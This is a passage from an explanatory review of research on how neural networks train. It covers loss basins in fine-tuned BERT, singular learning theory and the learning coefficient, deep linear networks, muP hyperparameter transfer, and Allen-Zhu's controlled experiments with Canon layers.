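Training history can also matter when the training recipe stays the same. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied many copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the copies did similarly well on ordinary test questions but differed on sentence pairs designed to mislead them. Some wrongly accepted inferences like the one from "The dog scared the cat" to "The dog was scared by the cat", because the words overlap.

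To see how two copies with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ were related, Juneja and colleagues tested the networks on the straight line between them:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If the loss rises along the way, a barrier separates the two copies. Barriers were low among copies that fell for the trick pairs and among copies that handled them well, but high between the two groups. Fine-tuning had therefore ended in two separate basins of low loss. Juneja and colleagues located the basins using ordinary questions alone, and a copy's basin predicted its performance on the trick pairs much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. They found a similar split in models that judged whether two questions meant the same thing.

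Finished copies were enough to discover the basins, but not to rule out the possibility that the poor performers were just slow and would have reached the better basin with more training. Saphra, a co-author, discusses this possibility in her essay. The checkpoints ruled it out for many of the poor performers. Copies near the boundary sometimes drifted into the better basin, while those deep inside either basin became more firmly settled there.

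It is unclear how widely the finding applies. It is clearest on two tasks with similar formats, and on a third task, judging grammaticality, outlying models were extremely rare. In image classifiers, researchers have mostly found a single basin after matching up equivalent neurons.

### Singular learning theory

*Developmental interpretability* is a research programme that aims to give the study of training history a mathematical basis. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed to understand a network one phase transition at a time, where a phase transition is a sudden change in the kind of solution the network uses. They took the mathematics from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded.

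The theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one list of weights. It spreads probability over all possible lists and revises the probabilities as examples arrive. After $n$ examples, the probability of a region $W$ of weight space depends on its *free energy*,

$$F_n(W) = -\log \int_W e^{-nL(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where $L(w)$ is the average loss and $\varphi(w)$ the probability density before any data. Lower free energy means higher probability.

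The factor $e^{-nL(w)}$ shrinks so fast that only weights with a loss within about $1/n$ of the region's minimum contribute much. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL}$, taken at the minimum, times the volume of these near-best weights. The *learning coefficient* $\lambda$ describes how that volume shrinks: the weights within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loss fill a volume roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ gives $n^{-\lambda}$, and taking the negative logarithm of the product gives

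$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

In a model with two weights and loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the near-best weights form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight makes no difference, so the near-best weights form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. When the data fix all $d$ weights, $\lambda$ equals $d/2$, and it is lower the more freedom the data leave. Neural networks have a lot of this freedom because many different weights compute the same function. $\lambda$ therefore measures the complexity of a solution better than the number of weights does.

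The formula predicts sudden changes because its two terms grow at different rates. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and $\lambda = 10$, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and $\lambda = 40$. After 30,000 examples, the simple solution is favored by about ten thousand to one. After 32,000, the complex one is favored by more than six thousand to one. A model in which the data fix every weight can't switch suddenly like this, because $\lambda$ would be $d/2$ everywhere and the learner would gradually approach the best weights.

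Actual training uses gradient descent, which moves a single list of weights, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. In 2023 Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are still the transitions the theory describes, because the same loss landscape shapes both. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the proposal favourably, called the link between the two kinds of learning a missing piece. Without that link, researchers usually derive predictions for an idealised Bayesian learner and test them on real networks, according to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025).

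Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, ran such a test on a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. At each checkpoint they moved the weights randomly around their current values and measured how much the loss rose on average. A small rise means a low $\lambda$. They then divided training into five stages, with boundaries where the curve of $\lambda$ levelled off, and looked for changes in the model during each stage.

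In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common longer phrases. It then developed heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Training runs with other seeds went through similar stages. Unlike the progress measures for modular addition, this method can be used without knowing the mechanism in advance, although someone still has to work out what changed.

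Despite the word "drives" in their title, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues say that a causal connection has yet to be established. They found no significant change in the fifth stage. In the third, $\lambda$ fell, whereas in the theory's standard examples it rises as the loss falls. The formula allows this, because a lower $\lambda$ also lowers the free energy, but they regard a full explanation as an open problem.

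The theory applies more easily to grokking, because the memorised solution and the general one fit the training data about equally well. The difference in free energy is therefore approximately $(\lambda_a - \lambda_b)\log n$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact formulas for $\lambda$ in one family of shallow networks. In its experiments, estimates of $\lambda$ tracked the onset of generalisation and correlated with how severe grokking was under different hyperparameters.

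Recent work on language models uses *susceptibilities*, which measure how a model's internal structure would respond to small shifts in the data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used them to map a 3-million-weight model through training and found that it developed in much the same way across four seeds. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters, about half of which matched features from a sparse autoencoder. The clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation, starting from a desired change in structure and working out how to alter the training data to produce it.

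$\lambda$ is hard to estimate in large models. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the standard method at that size lets the weights move so far that the model's predictions change. Restricting the weights enough to prevent this produces an estimate that reflects only the starting assumptions, not the data.

### Objections

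Biderman and colleagues answer several objections to a science of training. They tell engineers who think benchmarks and repairs are enough that success at one scale gives limited guidance at the next. They reply to sceptics who think networks are too complicated or too random for theory that curves already forecast the loss, and that thermodynamics and genetics use statistics to deal with randomness. Others would leave research to AI systems, whether or not people can follow the results. Biderman and colleagues fear that this would speed up iteration without principled control.

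They have more sympathy for safety researchers who want to reduce harm now, and agree that quick fixes are often necessary. But they also blame the habit of patching for recurring failures such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. That claim is harder to accept, because developers might understand exactly how such a weakness arises and still have no way to train a useful model without it.

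The analogy with evolution suggests hypotheses but proves little by itself, and Saphra does not treat it as literal. Evolution acts on populations whose members reproduce, while gradient descent adjusts one network in a direction calculated to lower a known loss. The evidence that selective neurons may be vestigial comes from experiments that penalised them at different times during training, not from their resemblance to the human tailbone.

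Biderman and colleagues also use Darwin to show that a theory can yield predictions without precise equations. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that a moth with a proboscis of that length existed. The moth was discovered more than four decades later. But Darwin had no record of how the orchid had evolved. He based his prediction on the flower's present form and a general theory, and a set of checkpoints does not supply such a theory.

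A stronger objection, and a fair one for much of the work, is that watching checkpoints is also description after the fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, separates developmental interpretability, which aims to understand how behaviours develop, from research that aims to forecast and control them. The objection does not apply to the experiments on selectivity and syntactic attention, because the researchers changed the training and measured the result. But they knew what to change because others had already found selective neurons and syntactic heads in finished models.

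Forecasting from a model's early history is still mostly a hope. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the early position of a fine-tuning run could reveal which strategy it will learn. In the discussion of the 2023 proposal for developmental interpretability, a reader asked whether anyone could predict a phase transition. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that $\lambda$ seems to show a transition sooner than training or test performance does, but that he didn't know whether this was soon enough to detect a structure as it starts to form.

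## The case for a mathematical theory of training

If trained networks are hard to read, one could instead study the training recipe, which people wrote. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how the network uses them to distinguish a cat from a dog.

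Lillicrap and Kording argue that people have so far understood systems only when they could describe them compactly. The code that trains a neural network is compact, but the weights probably can't be described compactly, because most of what they contain comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary detail. They conclude that, for now, people understand networks best through the architecture, objective and learning rule. They advise neuroscientists, their intended readers, to ask how the brain learns instead of how it works.

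Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the point about weights with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, despite a long history of instructional books. They estimate that there are around $10^{1600}$ reasonably likely Go games, so a rule that eliminated half of them would hardly help. Recognising objects is more like Go, because it draws on facts that people can't derive from a general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. Engineers who tried to compress image classifiers could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and people can't understand the compressed versions either.

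Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may one day find a language in which trained networks have short descriptions. They also make the practical argument that someone given only a trained classifier can do little with it except classify the same kinds of image, while someone who knows the training recipe can change it and train something else.

The argument has two weaknesses. The 100 lines leave out the data, which are also part of the recipe. More seriously, knowing the code doesn't let anyone predict the result. The rules of Go also fit on a page, but nobody can work out from them how a champion will play. Pythia's code is public, yet researchers still had to train the model and examine its internals to find out which attention head carries grammatical number. We lack a theory that predicts the result from the recipe.

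### Learning mechanics

Simon and thirteen colleagues think a mathematical theory of training is emerging. They call it "learning mechanics" because gradients move the weights through the space of possible settings, much as forces move objects through physical space.

Some proponents of a mathematical theory of training have set out seven requirements for it. It should be fundamental, meaning it starts from the equations of training and eventually derives any assumptions it makes along the way. It should also be mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble, meaning explicit about where it breaks down. They expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, which might include some of the toy models that interpretability researchers understand best.

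Their evidence comes from five lines of research:

- *Solvable settings* are simplified networks whose whole course of training people can calculate.
- *Limits* make networks simpler by letting their width or depth grow to infinity, as physicists do with the number of particles in a gas.
- *Empirical laws* connect aggregate quantities. The best known relate a model's final loss to its size, data and computing budget, though nobody can reliably derive their exponents.
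- *Theories of hyperparameters* explain how settings should change together. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, and halving the number of updates, often leaves the course of training nearly the same.
- *Universal behaviour* appears across different systems, such as the similar internal representations that researchers have found in separately trained models.

One of the empirical laws concerns the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss along some direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $k$ the curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to

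$$x_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta k)\,x$$

If $k$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 210, the distance to the minimum grows by 10% per step.

When researchers compute each gradient on the whole dataset, the steepest curvature typically rises to about this threshold, $2/\eta$, and hovers there without training blowing up. They call this regime the *edge of stability*. Theorists have a good quantitative explanation of why the curvature stops rising, which is that the oscillations push the weights toward flatter regions. They can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks. So the law predicts a property of the trained network from the learning rate, but nobody yet knows how that property affects the features the network learns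 or how it behaves.

### Deep linear networks

The classic solvable setting is the deep linear network, which omits the nonlinear function that ordinary networks apply between layers, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each layer is then a matrix, and a network with two layers computes $y = W_2 W_1 x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the extra layer changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other one. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved the resulting equations for learning.

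They assumed that the input variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The network can then learn only from the table of correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table into independent *modes*. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs with a strength $s$. In data about living things, a strong mode might link the input pattern that distinguishes animals from plants to the ability to move, and a weaker one might link the pattern that distinguishes canaries from robins to being yellow.

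Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the strengths with which the two layers pass on a given mode. The network as a whole passes it on with strength $a = w_1 w_2$, which should equal $s$, so the loss for this mode is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-a)^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\tau\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2\,(s-a), \qquad \tau\frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1\,(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. By the product rule, $a$ changes at the rate

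$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = (w_1^2 + w_2^2)(s-a)$$

If the two layers start out equal they stay equal, so $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ are both $a$, and

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a)$$

While $a$ is close to zero, the first factor keeps learning slow, because each layer receives its gradient through the other and both are weak. As $a$ approaches $s$ the second factor slows learning again. In between, $a$ rises quickly. The time it takes to get from a small starting value $a_0$ to half of $s$ is

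$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}$$

With $\tau = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.001$, a mode of strength 3 reaches half its final strength at $t \approx 1.33$, and a mode of strength 1 does so at $t \approx 3.45$. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its final strength. The network therefore learns the strong correlation first and appears not to learn the weak one for a long time.

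The formula also covers changes to the training setup. If training started with $a_0$ a thousand times smaller, the two times would be about 2.49 and 6.91, so the network would learn both modes later and the gap between them would double. Someone who knows the correlations, the learning rate and the starting weights can therefore predict what the network will learn, in what order and when, before the first update, which meets the demand that Biderman and colleagues make of a science of training.

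Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, which they generated from a branching family tree. The formula closely approximated the learning curves of linear networks with small random starting weights. It also reasonably approximated those of a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, though they warned that the fit probably depends on the task.

They also used the theory to improve the training recipe. They found that if a very deep linear network starts with random orthogonal matrices (which rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it) as its weights, learning time need not grow with depth, as it does with the usual bell-curve weights. These matrices also helped gradients pass through deep nonlinear networks. Orthogonal starting weights are now popular, according to *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023).

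The S-shaped curves bear on the sudden improvements that researchers have seen during training, such as grokking in modular addition and the jump in BERT's grammatical ability. A two-layer linear network can produce a long plateau and then a rapid rise because both layers start with small weights, without memorising a solution and later abandoning it. Grokking and the BERT jump may well have other causes, but a sudden improvement in a loss curve is not by itself evidence of the switch to a different kind of solution that singular learning theory might suggest.

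### Lazy and rich training

A linear network can never learn a nonlinear function. Theorists have therefore also tried a different simplification, which keeps the network nonlinear in its inputs but treats it as linear in its weights. If $\theta_0$ are the starting weights, the approximation is

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The linear approximation is accurate as long as the weights stay close to their starting values. This happens in very wide networks with conventional starting weights. Suppose the output is the sum of $n$ neurons' contributions divided by $\sqrt{n}$. To move the output by 1, each neuron's contribution needs to shift by only $1/\sqrt{n}$ if they all shift in the same direction. With 10,000 neurons that is 0.01, so the network can learn a task while each neuron hardly changes. Researchers call this *lazy* training.

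Lazy training is mathematically convenient because it amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of features, and theorists can accurately predict the error of such models on new data. But those features come from the random starting weights. Ordinary networks adapt their features to the data, so they often need far fewer examples than lazy models.

If the sum is divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$, each neuron has to shift by about 1 to move the output by 1, however many neurons there are. The neurons therefore change substantially, and training is *rich*. Simon and colleagues compare the difference to bending a material, where a small force deforms it without changing its internal structure and a larger one rearranges its atoms.

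The same contrast appears in networks of modest size. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and gathered around the directions that the three neurons used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. This matters for interpretability because the output multiplier determined whether the network would contain any learned features to find. An analyst studying the second, "lazy" network would mostly be looking at its random starting weights.

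Much of this work assumes that a real network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, just as a weather model approximates the atmosphere with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it. They say it would be refuted by a general benefit from finite size that nobody could obtain any other way.

### Scaling the learning rate with width

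The most useful result of this research so far is a rule for choosing learning rates. Developers can't afford to train large models repeatedly with different settings, so they want to find good settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. With conventional methods, this often fails. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu et al., 2022) reports that the best learning rate for simple image classifiers shifted by about a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192 neurons. The best rate for the narrowest network worked very badly in the widest, or made training diverge.

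If a neuron adds up $n$ incoming activations, each about 1 in size and multiplied by a random starting weight, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The sum is then only about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as one term, so starting weights of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ keep its size near 1.

The changes that training makes to the weights add up rather than cancel. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the activation that comes in through it. When a similar input appears again, each change is multiplied by an activation with the same sign as the one that produced it, so the products all have the same sign and their sum is about $n$ times as large as a single product. To keep this sum from growing with $n$, the changes have to be of size $1/n$. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient, so the learning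 rate must shrink as $1/n$.

Suppose a learning rate of 0.001 works well at width 256. One update can then shift a neuron's summed input by about $256 \times 0.001 = 0.256$. At width 4,096, the same rate would shift it by about 4.1, which is enough to wreck the computation. Dividing the rate by 16 brings the shift back to 0.256.

A single lower rate for the whole network would cause a different problem. The weights that turn each word into a list of activations do not add up more terms as the network gets wider, so at a sixteenth of the rate they would learn far too slowly. The *maximal update parameterization*, or μP, gives each type of layer its own rule so that all layers learn as fast as they can without blowing up. When the width grows from 256 to 4,096 and the optimiser is Adam, the rules are:

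| Weights | Spread of starting values | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | divided by 4 | divided by 16 |
| Output layer | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |

Transformers need one further change, to the scale of their attention scores.

The original derivation of μP used difficult mathematics about infinitely wide networks. Yang, Simon and Bernstein later obtained the same rules with elementary linear algebra. They measured a weight matrix by its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, and required this norm to be proportional to

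$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of outputs}}{\text{number of inputs}}}$$

for the starting weights and for every update. With larger updates, the changes in the activations would blow up as the network got wider, and with smaller ones they would vanish. Yang and colleagues call it feature learning when activations change by a fixed amount at every width. They note that any reasonable definition of the term would require this much. But it is a weak requirement, because it guarantees that features will change without determining what they will represent.

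Under μP, the same learning rate was best for a classifier of width 128 and one of width 8,192. According to *Tensor Programs V*, theory supports transferring several settings between models of different width: learning rates and their schedules, momentum, the scale of the starting weights and constant multipliers. In experiments on transformers, most of these settings also transferred across depth, batch size, text length and training time, as long as the small model met certain minimums, such as a width of about 256. The scale of the starting weights did not transfer well across depth. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, don't transfer reliably, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as model size.

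The largest test used the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model of width 256 with about 40 million weights and copied its settings to the full model of width 4,096. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run. The resulting model had a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. Overall, it was roughly as good as the published 13-billion-weight GPT-3.

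Two other differences between the models could each account for some of that improvement. Yang, Hu and colleagues discovered afterwards that the μP model had mistakenly used a different form of attention, and they had trained it with higher numerical precision to stop it from diverging. It also did worse on one test that supplied worked examples. Still, they had successfully trained a model of this size without tuning it directly. In a test on BERT, settings transferred with μP from a model with 13 million weights beat a well-tuned baseline for the version with 350 million, while settings copied without μP made training diverge.

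The theory does not fully explain this success. It shows that the best settings stop changing once a network is wide enough, but not why, in practice, this happens while added width still lowers the loss. If the loss levelled off at the same width, nobody would need the larger model. *Tensor Programs V* left this as a puzzle. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a small set of statistics about the weights stabilises quickly under μP and roughly governs the best settings, which they regard as a step toward an answer.

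### Physics and biology

Simon and colleagues do not want learning mechanics to replace interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. A mathematical theory can describe losses, curvatures and average changes in activations, but it is too low-level to explain what a feature means. They point out that nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, and that people invented deep learning for this kind of problem.

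One aim of learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of training, is to give interpretability firmer foundations. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that features are directions, that particular components carry out particular computations, that only a few features are active at a time, and that complex mechanisms consist of simpler ones. A theory of training might derive these assumptions and show when they fail. It might also explain why circuits form.

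Interpretability, in turn, would give theorists phenomena to explain and more realistic ideas about data, which they have often simplified drastically. This has already happened with modular addition and with induction heads, whose formation theorists have since modelled. Theory's contributions to interpretability are still mostly plans. Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a feature among their open problems, so interpretability researchers can't yet use their theory to check whether they have found one.

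Lillicrap and Kording doubted the comparison with physics in 2019. A few variables such as temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past. Neurons differ from one another and carry traces of a lifetime of experience. They concluded that no compact description of this kind could perform a complex task such as recognising objects.

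This objection is largely compatible with learning mechanics, which is meant to predict aggregate quantities, not to reproduce a network's computations. The best learning rate for a wide network may depend very little on which neuron does what, although that matters a great deal for how Pythia-1B chooses between "is" and "are".

### Replies to sceptics, and a sceptical review

Some sceptics say that if a theory of deep learning were possible, someone would have found it by now. Simon and colleagues answer that the success of deep learning is recent, that it has given theorists many new phenomena to explain, and that most major sciences took decades to develop. They concede that current theory studies objects far simpler than a language model, but argue that a "local" theory of one component, such as μP, can be useful long before anyone understands the whole system.

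Others expect AI systems to understand themselves before people understand them. Simon and colleagues think human experts are more likely to remain involved, at least for a transitional period, and that people will need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems.

In *Quick Paper Review*, posted on the Alignment Forum in April 2026, LawrenceC considered this last reply the weakest. LawrenceC found the case that there will be some theory stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful, and wrote that most research in learning mechanics has explained known phenomena and produced little of practical use apart from rules for scaling hyperparameters. LawrenceC thought even those rules could have come from experiments or simple toy models, and had heard from engineers that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with large language models.

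The objection about toy models is weak, because a simple derivation is still theory, and Simon and colleagues explicitly prefer simple insight to technical complexity. It is harder to say whether experiments alone would have been enough. Developers had long guessed the settings of large models from small ones, with inconsistent results, before they learned from μP which quantities to hold constant. The engineers' testimony is secondhand, but it is evidence against any claim that theory already guides the training of language models.

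Nguyen (2026), of Google DeepMind, gives a more favourable assessment in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Nguyen names the scaling of hyperparameters with width and the empirical laws for the loss as predictions in deep learning that extend far beyond the cases where they were first tested. But Nguyen agrees that such theories are rare, and observes that practitioners still rely on extensive search and expert intuition to choose hyperparameters.

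LawrenceC also objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that any particular network has learned, and so could not be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues would largely agree, since they leave such questions to interpretability. Even a complete learning mechanics, as they describe it, would therefore cover only part of what people want from a science of learned systems. A developer might be able to predict a model's loss and choose its learning rate with confidence without knowing whether the model would learn to deceive its users.

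In the comments on the review, a reader argued that theory has had so little contact with the best language models because it lacks a theory of data. LawrenceC replied that learning also depends on the learner, since a rock can't generalise however much data it gets. LawrenceC also thought toy models of *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, had arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because they led to sparse autoencoders that at least one leading AI company uses in production.

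Simon and colleagues think both a theory of data and a theory of learning are necessary. The deep linear network shows how much depends on the data. When its inputs are uncorrelated, the correlations between inputs and outputs are the only information from the dataset that affects training, and theorists who know them can calculate the rest. Language models may also learn from a small set of statistics, but nobody yet knows what those would be for English text.

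## The case for controlled training experiments

Developers don't need a theory to find out what an ingredient of a training recipe does. They can train some models with it and some without it, and compare the results. Done carefully, this takes five steps:

1. Pick one ingredient to vary, such as a type of layer or the share of some kind of text in the data, and keep the rest of the recipe fixed.
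2. Decide before training which ability to measure, and how.
3. Train models with each version of the ingredient.
4. Repeat with different random seeds, to learn how much scores vary by chance.
5. Test the finding on larger models and more realistic data.

Let $m(R, s)$ be the score of a model trained with recipe $R$ and seed $s$, and let $R'$ be the same recipe with the one change. After $n$ runs of each, the estimated effect of the change is

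$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(R', s'_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(R, s_i)$$

If $\hat\Delta$ is large compared with the chance variation, the ingredient caused the difference. Observation alone does not support that conclusion. Two companies' models may differ in architecture, but they also differ in data, size and tuning, so nobody can attribute a gap in their scores to the architecture. Studies of checkpoints have a similar problem, which is why Olsson and colleagues ran a controlled training experiment on models with smeared keys, and Chen and colleagues ran one that suppressed syntactic attention in BERT.

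The causal claim covers only the effect of one ingredient, within one training recipe, on one measure. The same ingredient may have no effect in another architecture, and the experiment doesn't explain why the ingredient works.

### Why small comparisons fail

Academic researchers often compare architectures by training models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. In *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers modelled on idealised physics experiments, Allen-Zhu (2025) argues that random variation obscures the differences in most such comparisons. The architectures' scores often differ by about 2 percentage points, but changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 9 on a test of extracting facts from documents.

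More runs would reduce the error, but slowly. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of $\hat\Delta$ with $n$ runs of each version is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With $\sigma = 2$ points, a comparison of two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points. Detecting a difference of 1 point requires a standard error of about 0.5, which takes 32 runs of each version.

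For some abilities, extra runs don't help. Allen-Zhu gave the models the birth years of three people, followed by three statements of the form "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked for Bob's birth year. Models of this size scored between 30% and 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among the three years. If every architecture scores at chance, the test can't show which one reasons better.

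### Five artificial tasks

Allen-Zhu responded by training much smaller models, with fewer than 100 million weights for most tasks, on artificial data that contain plenty of practice in a single skill. In one task, Depo, the model reads a list of links in scrambled order, such as C→D, B→A, A→C and D→B. It must then name, say, the third item after A, which is B, without writing down the steps in between. Depo measures *reasoning depth*, the number of links a model can follow internally. The lists contain up to 375 items, and the training data include both short and long chains so that the model can learn short chains before longer ones.

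The other tasks follow the same principle. Mano uses nested arithmetic modulo 23. $(5 \times 7) + (4 - 9)$ equals 30 in ordinary arithmetic, so the model should answer 7. Capo measures how many facts from invented biographies a model can store per weight. Each biography appears only 100 times in training, because after 1,000 appearances the differences between architectures shrink.

Within each comparison, all the models trained for the same number of steps on the same data in the same order, and Allen-Zhu reported each architecture's best result over several learning rates. Chance still affected the results, and on Mano smaller models sometimes beat larger ones even with two seeds and four learning rates. Allen-Zhu therefore ran most tasks at three levels of difficulty with four model sizes, and looked for differences between architectures that held throughout. These differences can be very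 large, such as 90% against 5%. They show which architecture learns a skill faster with a fixed amount of training, but an architecture that fails might still succeed with more.

### Canon layers

The tasks led Allen-Zhu to make a small addition to the transformer. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between token positions, which Allen-Zhu considers excessive when the information has to travel only one step. Induction heads, for example, need an earlier attention head just to move information that one step.

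A *Canon layer*, named after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody at fixed delays, does the local copying directly. If $h_t$ is the list of activations at position $t$, the layer replaces it with

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

The sum covers the current token and the three before it. The symbol $\odot$ means that each entry in the list has its own weights, which the network learns. Suppose one entry has the value 4 at the current token and 2, 0 and 1 at the three tokens before it, and its weights are 0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Its new value is $4 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0.1 = 5.1$. Because the weights differ from entry to entry, the contributions of the earlier tokens remain distinguishable. Even fixed random weights improved the models noticeably, but using the same few weights for every entry could make them worse.

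Allen-Zhu put Canon layers at four places in every block of the transformer: before and inside the attention heads, and before and inside the neurons. In the small models they added about 0.5% to the number of weights. The gains on the five tasks were:

| Task | What the model has to do | Gain from Canon layers |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow links in a scrambled list | 2 to 4 times as many links |
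| Brevo | List everything that an item depends on | Problems about 30% larger |
| Capo | Store facts from invented biographies | 10–15% more per weight |
| Mano | Work out nested arithmetic | Expressions about 30% longer |
| Lano | Write sequences that obey an ambiguous grammar | Grammars about twice as hard |

On the easier version of Depo, the standard transformer scored almost zero when it had to follow four links, but with Canon layers it scored above 50% even with eight links. The gain depended on the model. On the smallest Brevo problems, Canon layers raised the smallest transformer's score from 42% to 84%, while the largest scored 92% with or without them.

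Canon layers double or quadruple the number of links the network can follow, and that gain in depth is too large to explain by saving one layer of attention. When Allen-Zhu put Canon layers in the first block only, most of the gain disappeared. In some runs, models with and without Canon layers learned to follow a single link equally fast and differed only on longer chains.

Allen-Zhu therefore thinks Canon layers speed up learning that happens in stages. A network that has learned to follow three links may have discarded details it needs for the fourth. To recover them, the training signal from the harder problems has to reach lower layers and earlier tokens, and Canon layers give it a short path. This explanation fits the experiments, but they tested it less directly than the gain itself. Allen-Zhu expects a standard transformer could reach similar accuracy with unlimited training.

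Controlled experiments can also correct a mistaken attribution. Some newer architectures store earlier text in a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every token, which reduces the computation needed for long texts. One of them, Mamba2, has a more elaborate rule for updating its memory than another, gated linear attention, and normally performs better. But Mamba2 also has a small built-in component that mixes neighbouring tokens. When Allen-Zhu removed it, Mamba2 fell to the level of gated linear attention, so most of its advantage had come from a component that few people would have credited. With Canon layers added, gated linear attention matched or beat Mamba2.

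The history of Canon layers makes it harder to treat controlled training and interpretability as rivals, because people who looked inside trained models helped to find the idea and controlled training then measured how much it helped. Allen-Zhu traces the idea to an earlier study in the series, on transformers trained on artificial grammars. The researchers replaced learned attention with plain averages over recent tokens, and the models did almost as well as those with a modern form of attention. They also analysed the internals of trained models and found that hidden activations captured the structure of the grammar and that attention passed information around much as a parsing algorithm would. Olsson and colleagues' smeared keys, which blend each key with the one before it, are a narrower version of the same mixing and came directly from analysing a circuit.

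### Tests on natural text

Allen-Zhu's first test of Canon layers on ordinary web text used models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. The layers clearly helped some weak architectures, but any gain for the standard transformer was too small to distinguish from chance.

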